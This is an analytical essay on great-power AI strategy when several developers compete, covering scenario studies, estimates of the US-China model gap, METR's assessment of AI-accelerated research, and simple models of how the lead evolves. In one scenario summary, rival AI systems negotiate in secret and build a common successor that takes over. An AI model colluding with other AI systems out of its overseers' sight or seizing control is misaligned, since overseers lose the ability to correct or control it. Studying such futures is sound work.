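# Great-power strategy when several AI developers compete and none has a monopoly

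## The scenario and how it differs from a monopoly

In competitive coexistence, several rival AI developers stay near the frontier of the technology and none can shut the others out. Its opposite is a monopoly, in which one state or company alone holds the most capable systems. Competitive coexistence is harder to handle when very capable AI arrives sooner than governments had planned for and developers in more than one country are only months apart. A great power such as the United States or China then has to act quickly, knowing that its main rival has the same technology or will have it soon.

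The scenario assumes that several contenders can build frontier systems, that they are only months apart, and that governments get little warning before the jump in capability. If any of these conditions changes, planners face a different problem. If one developer dominates, everyone else has to decide whether to catch up with it, restrain it or accept its lead. If there are very many developers, including small firms and private groups, a state has nobody to negotiate with whose agreement would settle anything. With years of warning, governments have time to make budgets, alliances and export controls work, though they may still use them badly.

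The point at which a lead becomes dominance is a matter of convention, but two groups of scenario-writers put it at about a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts a developer as a clear front-runner once it is at least a year ahead, and calls the American lead over China narrow when it is under a year. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes one future of American dominance in which everyone else trails by more than a year in building the technology and by several years in using it.

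The importance of a lead measured in months depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a developer's useful output (research done per day, say) doubles every $d$ months, and a follower travels the same path $L$ months behind. The leader's output is then $2^{L/d}$ times the follower's. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of a year, that ratio is about 1.4, which a determined rival can tolerate. If the doubling time is one month, the same lead gives a ratio of 64. A gap that looks like healthy competition today could therefore become something close to a monopoly if progress sped up sharply, even if the follower remained the same number of months behind. This calculation leaves out a good deal, including whether more output translates into more power, but it shows why surprise and closeness have to be considered together.

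Cold War writers used "competitive coexistence", alongside the Soviet slogan of "peaceful coexistence", for a rivalry in which two blocs contested trade, aid and allies while avoiding direct war. Some writers on relations between the United States and China have since revived the phrase. The term is not settled in AI strategy, where people more often say "multipolar". On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, the entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition covers both a world of two AI powers and a world of ten thousand, so it is too broad for a planner who needs to know how many rivals there are.

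### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking tasks about as well as skilled people. Pavel and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

People often confuse AGI with superintelligence. In 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful new technologies, held a workshop in San Francisco on when AGI might arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) records that the proposed starting definition of AGI was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and that some participants objected. The definition matters because it affects what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on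 a series of RAND exercises in which players advised the US government on the day after a claim that AGI had been achieved. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning an extra benefit from reaching AGI first rather than reaching or adopting it second, wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

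A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom's definition, quoted in Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), requires technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, tightens this to having an effective counter to every possible move by an opponent. The Centre for Future Generations uses a much less demanding test, AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, for example through much better missile defence or by disabling military sites. A country that could stop an enemy's missiles would pass this last test but might still be unable to police its own networks, let alone counter every move a rival might make. The meaning of a prediction that a lead in AI will be "decisive" therefore depends on which definition the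 forecaster is using.

Takahashi also gives a reason to doubt that a small lead produces domination. To stay on top of its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do, and the computation needed for many prediction problems grows steeply with the number of variables. If predicting $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps, doubling an agent's computing power lets it predict one more variable, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten. A modest edge in computing therefore gives only a slight edge in foresight. Takahashi allows that a contender that gains a large temporary advantage by luck might make it permanent before the others catch up. The argument deserves some weight, but Takahashi assumes part of the conclusion by supposing that inventions spread at a constant rate and that imbalances between competitors even out with time.

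The last basic idea is spillover, knowledge or capability that passes from one developer to another without a sale or an agreement. It happens when a researcher changes jobs, a paper reveals a method, or a spy copies a file. AI is unusually exposed to theft because a finished model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), by the Prague AI company GoodAI, lists three ways in which several AGIs with different owners might appear at about the same time: a leak from the first developer, where poor security may have been the leader's only mistake; rivals who were already close; or a creator who gives the system away. In the first and third cases, spillover ends the monopoly.

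### How scenario-writers reached the case

Much of the discussion goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which examined whether the front-runner in machine intelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom worried that a machine that reached strong superintelligence even a few months before any other might have time to suppress its competitors and establish a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order. The book also covered multipolar outcomes, in which no such power emerges. It focused mostly on where the world would end up and gave less attention to how a government should behave while several contenders were still competing.

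Others soon studied the scenario with many powers. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of a workshop in January 2015 and divides its questions into how such a world might come about, what would happen in it, and how to make it safe. On 29 May 2017, the AI Roadmap Institute, founded by GoodAI, held a small workshop on the AI race at GoodAI's offices in Prague. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes two diagrams. One covers the period before AGI. The other starts when an imaginary company, C1, builds the first AGI, and traces the choices open to C1, governments and rogue actors.

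Afanasjeva and colleagues state flatly that first-mover advantage will decide the race, because they expect the first system's abilities to grow exponentially and leave others unable to catch up. They do not argue for this at length, and it is hard to reconcile with GoodAI's roadmap of the following year, which treats the arrival of several AGIs as a serious possibility. In the roadmap, several AGIs lead either to a war between their owners or to a stable order like the one after the Second World War. A monopoly leads to conquest, to abundance or great inequality, or to C1 quietly leaving Earth to explore the universe. This tree of outcomes is fairly crude, as its makers more or less admit, but it shows coexistence and monopoly as branches from the same starting point.

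Participants in the Prague workshop also observed that developers, safety researchers and investors expect AGI at different dates, and that if some of them repeatedly announce it too early, the rest stop listening. Afanasjeva and colleagues compare this to the boy who cried wolf. A government that no longer believes AGI will arrive soon could misjudge the danger of a rogue developer deploying an unsafe system. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested planning with probabilities instead of a single date, such as a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance of AGI in 15 to 400 years.

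The 2017 Foresight white paper, subtitled "Timeframes & Policy", has no scenario in which AGI arrives early with several contenders. Its three scenarios are cybersecurity flaws, problems from near-term AI, and cooperation between great powers on the way to AGI. The group distrusted its own forecasts, which ranged from 0 to 80 years (the zero partly because some participants held that civilisation as a whole already counts as a superintelligence), and Duettmann sorted the risks by type instead of by date. The paper does cover each element of the missing scenario separately. Participants gave some weight to arrival within 5 to 10 years. One passage describes a "hard take-off", in which a system improves itself to superintelligence in weeks, days or hours, and another discusses several players working towards AGI at once. Nobody combined the three, although the group suggested early and delayed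 take-off as a topic for a later meeting.

The paper gives an early argument for why coexistence might be unstable. Suppose several powers have conflicting goals, and occasionally one of them briefly has offensive technology that beats everyone's defences. If each expects its rivals to gain the same advantage later, whoever has it now has a strong reason to attack before losing it. On this reasoning, a multipolar world is safe in the long run only if defence, or the ability to retaliate, always keeps the advantage over attack. Participants countered that concentrated power invites abuse and that rivals check one another. A single leader would have room to slow down for safety, but others would have a strong incentive to threaten it, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The group reached no consensus. The answer seems to depend mainly on the balance between attack and defence, on which there was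 little evidence in 2017.

The institute's next meeting, in 2018, was about coordination, which 72% of those surveyed had voted for. The resulting paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, has the same main title as the first. In it, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommend early cooperation on low-stakes matters, so that habits and channels exist before the stakes rise. They also recommend building a community of experts and officials who trust one another enough to coordinate quickly. These are sensible preparations for a surprise, though the paper does not describe what the surprise might be. It also warns against treating China as one closed actor with a single AI plan, because many agencies and companies there pursue their own aims. By 2025 such discussions were giving more attention to short timelines. The main finding of the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was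 that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### RAND's eight futures

The most systematic treatment is the RAND study by Pavel and colleagues. It describes eight possible futures by combining two ways AGI development could proceed, with many actors racing closely or one in the lead, and four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

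| Who develops AGI | The United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenarios were drafted from a review of academic writing and, because the field has little theory, from statements by industry, journalists and technologists. They were then tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and revised. The approach borrows from assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners write down what a plan takes for granted and then pick signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption failing.

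Pavel and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They chose futures for their impact rather than their probability, because even a small chance of catastrophe can deserve a plan. Most interviewees were AI experts, so the set of futures may lean towards technical causes and share the experts' blind spots. The two axes also affect each other, since export controls change how many developers there are. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the eight futures in the table are equally likely, or to treat Cold War 2 as a forecast because it sounds familiar.

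Cold War 2 is the closest match to competitive coexistence. The United States and China are both at the forefront of AI. Each tries and fails to keep research and resources from the other, so they end up with roughly equivalent AGI. The United States keeps rough economic and military parity but loses its clear edge. Both sides court other countries with investment, infrastructure and partnerships, and try to lock them into American or Chinese AI. Taiwan and the South China Sea remain disputed, now with autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines and AI-driven cyberweapons in the area, and many people fear that a miscalculation could start a war. Neither government believes it can let the other pull ahead, so neither slows down, and they have little room to coordinate on safety.

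This future assumes that credible alternatives to American AGI exist, and that AGI stays so expensive in chips, data centres and power that only large firms and states can build it. The second assumption limits the number of players to two. To reduce the danger, Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about what each side is developing, and talks between non-officials, known as Track Two diplomacy. Such talks have eased earlier rivalries.

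RAND puts a future of parity in the column where America's adversaries gain because it measures change from the position before AGI, and parity would be a loss for the United States relative to that position. Pavel and colleagues mention a possible fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain proportionally on the rest of the world, but they include it in the first two columns because such a rise usually favours one side. This is defensible for an American audience, but a planner in Beijing would sort the same events differently, and a planner in Delhi or Paris might care most about the fifth outcome, which has no column of its own.

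Cheap AGI would turn Cold War 2 into The Wild Frontier. In that scenario, chips become widely available, developers release powerful models openly or thieves steal the weights, and states can no longer control who has the technology. Companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own ends, and some of them train superintelligence with few precautions. Both the United States and its rivals lose power to a wider set of actors. Competitive coexistence falls between this wide proliferation and monopoly.

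Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads also begins with many developers, in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. Defence keeps pace with attack, so the military balance holds. The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny their adversaries chips and other inputs, which widens the gap in their favour. This requires the allies to keep cooperating on export controls, since the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. It also requires a technical lead to bring geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would, since a fast follower might get most of the benefit. If so, the first two scenarios in the top row are much more alike than they look.

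In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty restricting AI development, which the United States and China both sign but evade. The bottom row contains the monopoly scenarios. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of AI development because the technology favours attackers. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits centralised regimes, and China spreads its influence through surveillance technology and infrastructure. In The AGI Coup, centralised development weakens both the United States and its adversaries, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, war halts it.

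None of the scenarios in the top row depends on surprise. Pavel and colleagues note that a rapid arrival would leave governments little time to adapt, but they do not use speed as an axis. Cold War 2 seems to describe a rivalry that has had years to settle.

### Adding speed

*Advanced AI*, a paper by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios along two axes. The first is speed, meaning whether AI that automates AI research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off. The second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead development. Nine yes-or-no parameters underlie these axes, including whether there is a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, or a binding international safety agreement. They give 512 combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped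 the rest into about ten types, and produced five stories with two endings each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, uses a similar method with six uncertainties and five narratives.

The team ruled out some scenarios on disputable grounds. For example, it rejected any arms race without automated AI research, defined as AI that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. But governments race for things they believe to be decisive, and they may start well before they have evidence.

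Two of the five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* bear on competitive coexistence. In "Arms race", the United States secretly pools the work of its three leading AI companies, and China forms its own consortium in response. In 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help, and by June China has caught up. It then falls somewhat behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks practical know-how that the stolen weights don't provide. In July 2028 China proposes a pause on military AI, tied to its own action in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause. The story can then end in either a war over Taiwan or a fragile equilibrium of competing blocs. Both endings involve the same rivals with the same gap between them, so the size of the gap does not by itself determine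 whether coexistence lasts.

"Take-off" is closer to the full case, with short leads and little warning. The leading American company openly releases an agent and announces that it has reached AGI. The public had heard rumours of hidden progress but had seen nothing like this, and the released model is already five months behind the company's internal systems. Two days later its Chinese competitor publishes rival models that are better at software engineering but weaker at general reasoning. When the American company later releases a much stronger system, the Chinese competitor takes two months to respond with a set of superintelligent agents. American officials give up hope of a decisive advantage, and the President grows uneasy about a company whose abilities most of the government has never seen. The scenario has two endings, and neither is a balance between great powers. In one, AI systems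 look after people, who are prosperous but no longer control their own affairs. In the other, the rival AI systems negotiate in secret and agree to build a common successor, which takes over.

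## Measuring the lead and judging whether it will last

Competition is moderate when a few serious contenders are months apart, as opposed to one dominant developer or very many small ones. This was roughly the situation in early December 2026, when three American firms held the frontier and the best Chinese developers were probably four to nine months behind. There was fairly good evidence that at least one leader had begun to move faster with the help of its own AI, and much weaker evidence that this was widening the gap. Published estimates of the American lead over China ranged from weeks to nine months in the second half of 2026 alone, so a planner needs to know how people arrive at them.

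### Counting the contenders

According to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

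Counts of notable AI models also put the United States and China ahead of everyone else. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives forty for the United States in 2024, fifteen for China and three for Europe. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists fifty American models and thirty Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026).

A developer can build a notable model and still be some way behind the leaders. On 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took all of the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth. Counting only the developers in the top ten gives three contenders, all in the United States. A planner should probably also count any developer that could reach today's frontier within a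 year, which adds several Chinese firms.

Gul argues that having many AI developers keeps China in the race even if one or two companies do badly, and means that more companies could surprise outsiders. But it also spreads China's computing power thinly. Even without new chips, the Chinese government could quickly concentrate that power by pooling the resources of its leading firms.

### Measuring the gap

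Most estimates of the gap combine several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into an index. The research group Epoch AI has the longest consistent record. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The Centre for Future Generations would speak of a clear front-runner once the lead reaches one year, and the gap has been both above and below that threshold within about three years.

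Other measurements swung widely during 2026. The Stanford index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Estimates then rose. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. By 8 December, the gap on the Artificial Analysis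 index had grown to 18 points from 4 in January, with MiniMax-M4 scoring 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65.

China appeared to nearly catch up and then lose most of a year between July and November, but only part of that reversal was real. Huxiu notes that in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Another part came from a change in the test. The fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent, and Chinese models were weaker at the research and software engineering those tasks involve. A comparison between January and December therefore reflects changes in both the models and the test.

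Developers can tune their models to public test questions, on purpose or not, so private questions are better evidence in that respect, but they require trust in whoever holds them. One commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took a US government evaluation from May 2026 to show that DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public benchmarks and that the model was less generally intelligent on unseen tasks. The same commenter offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. Because of that second possibility, planners in Beijing would be right to want a test of their own.

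Percentages and points also don't show how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. One point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or a very large one, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, scores can support a claim that one model is ahead, but not that the gap has halved. This is a good reason to measure the lead in months, which only requires finding out when the leader was at the follower's present level.

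Measuring a lead in months is difficult because scores jump with each new release. Suppose a follower scores 100 in June, and the leader scored 98 in January and 104 in March. The follower is five months behind the lower-scoring model and three behind the higher-scoring one, and a straight line between the two gives about 4.3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 sets out these three options and prefers the last, fitting smooth lines to both sides' releases. The choice can move an estimate by a couple of months, which is a lot when the whole lead is six. The jumps in scores also explain some of the excitement after each big Chinese release, when the gap is smallest.

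Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. A Mozilla report gives the same four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Epoch AI has also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The two lag figures would match if the frontier had lately been rising at 24 points a year. The mismatch could reflect faster recent progress or just uneven releases, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

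The most serious omission in all of these measures is the models that laboratories hold back. If the leader publishes a model $h_L$ months after building it, and the follower waits $h_F$ months, then

$$\text{true lead} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F.$$

If the follower's public models trail the leader's by six months, and the leader waits three months to release a model while the follower waits one, the true lead is eight months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. If American firms became more secretive, the public gap would shrink while the true one stayed the same, so a narrowing public gap does not always mean the follower is catching up. Public models can also mislead about the pace of progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise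 kept its old pace, though its public models alone could support that view.

Computing power is harder to hide, and on this measure the American lead is much larger. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips on which developers train and run AI, and China had 15%. That figure is old for this field. Huxiu cites a more recent estimate that one leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. The ratio between these companies is far above the five to one between the countries, as one would expect if China divides a smaller stock among more developers. But computing power doesn't measure how efficiently a developer uses its chips, and the short lags of 2026 suggest that Chinese firms have used theirs well.

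Adoption is the measure closest to economic effect, but it has the worst data. Gul uses OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. The Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models there, and within twelve months of that release MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through the marketplace. LongCat 2.0 reached the top three within weeks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and care about price, so they don't represent banks, ministries or armies well. Chinese models also have less of a price advantage than they did. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

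Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in released models, plus some allowance for what American firms have not released. Competition between the two countries was still moderate in December 2026, though closer to the edge of that category than in July.

### From months to capability

A lead in months is hard to interpret until someone converts it into what the leader can do and the follower can't. The best tool for this is the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable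 answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

In the earlier formula for a lead of $L$ months, this doubling time gives a ratio of $2^{L/3.6}$ between the two sides' time horizons.

| Lead in months | Ratio of time horizons | Where such a lead appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | |
| 4 | 2.2 | Open-weight models in 2026, and China's smallest lag since 2023 |
| 6 | 3.2 | |
| 7 | 3.8 | China's average lag since 2023 |
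| 9 | 5.7 | The upper estimate from late November 2026 |

The ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's is fairly robust to errors in the underlying data. METR takes the average time of successful human attempts as the true length of each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the ratio for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would affect leader and follower about equally, so it would mostly cancel out in the ratio. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a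 bias that remains untested.

A country with a six-month lead isn't 3.2 times as powerful just because its models can handle tasks 3.2 times as long. If the leader's models manage 27-hour tasks and the follower's manage 8.5-hour ones, the follower can still give its models a full day's work, and may be able to split some longer jobs into day-sized pieces. The leader's advantage depends on whether any important tasks fall between those two lengths and are hard to split. An attack on a well-defended network might be such a task, but most office work probably isn't.

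The measure also covers only a narrow part of what matters. The models did worse on METR's newer tests of work where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons don't measure how much a state can use its models. A state with five times the computing power can run many more copies of an equally good model, and one with better models but slow ministries may use them less than a rival uses its own. National power also depends on factories, allies, soldiers and nuclear weapons, which grow more slowly than time horizons, with their doubling time of 3.6 months. The ratio measures only the gap between models,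 so planners need other evidence for the rest of the estimate.

### Evidence that the leaders are speeding up

The analysis so far treats the lead as fixed. The argument that it will grow is that AI now does part of the work of AI research, so the developer with the best AI does research fastest, builds better AI sooner, and extends its lead. Segal applies this argument to countries and says the middle powers may never catch up if frontier models need colossal resources and can also improve themselves quickly.

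The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

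The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, the company's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

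METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

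Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

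Anthropic's public statements may have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In an August document, it said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of that document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, based on what it expected from future models.

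The assessment is strong evidence that something changed at Anthropic but weaker evidence about the lead, because METR compared the company with its own past and not with its rivals. If OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had all doubled their pace as well, no company would have pulled ahead. Huxiu reports that the AI agents of an average OpenAI researcher now do 5.7 working days of work in a day, up from half a day, which suggests the change is not confined to one American company. Comparable figures for Chinese developers would help a planner more than a more precise figure for Anthropic. The redactions also affect governments unequally. The US Congress could subpoena the full report, which Mowshowitz supports, while Beijing would have to steal it or guess what the redacted parts contain.

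### Whether computing power will slow the feedback

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't reduce how much their experiments need. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much this constraint matters, although Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws alarming conclusions from it.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If training compute grows as before, the efficiency gains have to speed up by more than two for overall progress to double. Where they normally supply half of progress, they must come three times as fast; where they supply two thirds, two and a half times. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding those gains takes both labour and experiments, and in a simple model where the two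 matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

If experiment compute stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

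A square-root relationship between labour and the pace of discovery implies that AI is already doing a great deal for Anthropic's researchers, and that each further doubling of the pace needs another fourfold increase in labour. If experiments are a stricter bottleneck than the square root assumes, the returns fall off faster. In the extreme case, where half of the work can't be sped up, even infinitely fast progress on the other half would only double the overall pace. Cotra still thinks the gains could compound very rapidly, with a naive extrapolation reaching superintelligence within a year, because better models would keep supplying the extra labour.

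Events since the start of 2026 have favoured those who expected little slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early in the year, put growth in time horizons at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues still found in November. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Many informed people had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

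Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but all are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so reward a model automatically. Research also involves choosing what to work on, and in METR's tests the models were weakest at that kind of judgement. Judgement may therefore become a bottleneck before chips do.

Computing limits should give a follower little comfort. They slow the feedback for everyone, but least for whoever has the most chips. If experiments are the bottleneck in research, a five-to-one American advantage in computing power matters more than it would if progress depended only on clever software. Computing limits make a sudden runaway less likely and a slow, expensive widening of the gap more likely.

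### A model of the gap

A small model helps to separate the forces involved. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its rates. Let $g$ be the gap in months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace before AI began to help. The leader, with some help from AI, advances by 1.5 such months each month. The follower advances by 1.0 through its own work, plus $0.1g$ from spillovers, since a follower that is further behind has more to learn from the leader. The gap then changes each month by

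$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 1.5 - (1.0 + 0.1g) = 0.5 - 0.1g.$$

The gap stops changing at $g = 5$. If it is smaller than that, the leader's greater speed widens it, and if it is larger, spillovers narrow it. At that point the follower moves as fast as the leader but stays permanently behind. Halving the spillover rate to 0.05 makes the gap settle at 10, so a leader can double its advantage by letting less of its research out, without doing any better research.

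These gaps are measured in months of ordinary progress, not calendar months. Once the gap has settled, the follower also makes 1.5 months of ordinary progress per calendar month, so it reaches the leader's current position in about 3.3 calendar months if the gap is 5, and about 6.7 if it is 10. A planner who confuses the two units will overestimate how much time a fast-moving leader has.

Now let being ahead make the leader faster still, by $f$ times $g$. With a spillover rate of $s$, the equation becomes

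$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 0.5 + (f - s)g.$$

If $f$ is smaller than $s$, the gap still settles, at $0.5/(s - f)$. If $f$ is larger than $s$, the gap grows faster and faster, without limit. Each case in the table starts from a gap of 5.

| Spillover rate $s$ | Feedback $f$ | Gap after one year | Gap after three years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 7.3 | 9.2 | Settles at 10 |
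| 0.10 | 0.08 | 9.3 | 15.3 | Settles at 25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 11 | 23 | Grows by half a month each month |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 13.1 | 36.6 | Grows faster and faster |

After one year, a gap that will level off ($f = 0.08$) and one that will keep growing ($f = 0.12$) differ by less than four months. A government could easily mistake one for the other, because measurements of either side can be off by a couple of months and laboratories may hold some of their work back. The difference is obvious by the third year, but the follower's options may be much worse by then. Near the threshold, a small change such as cutting spillovers by a fifth could also make a stable race unstable.

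The evidence is strongest for the leader's basic speed. The model's value of 1.5 is plausible because it falls between METR's figures of 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic. There is much less evidence for the follower's own speed. Chinese developers have kept up with the advancing frontier, staying four to fourteen months behind it since 2023, but this doesn't show how much of their progress was their own work. LongCat's training on Chinese chips suggests that part of their capacity no longer depends on American suppliers.

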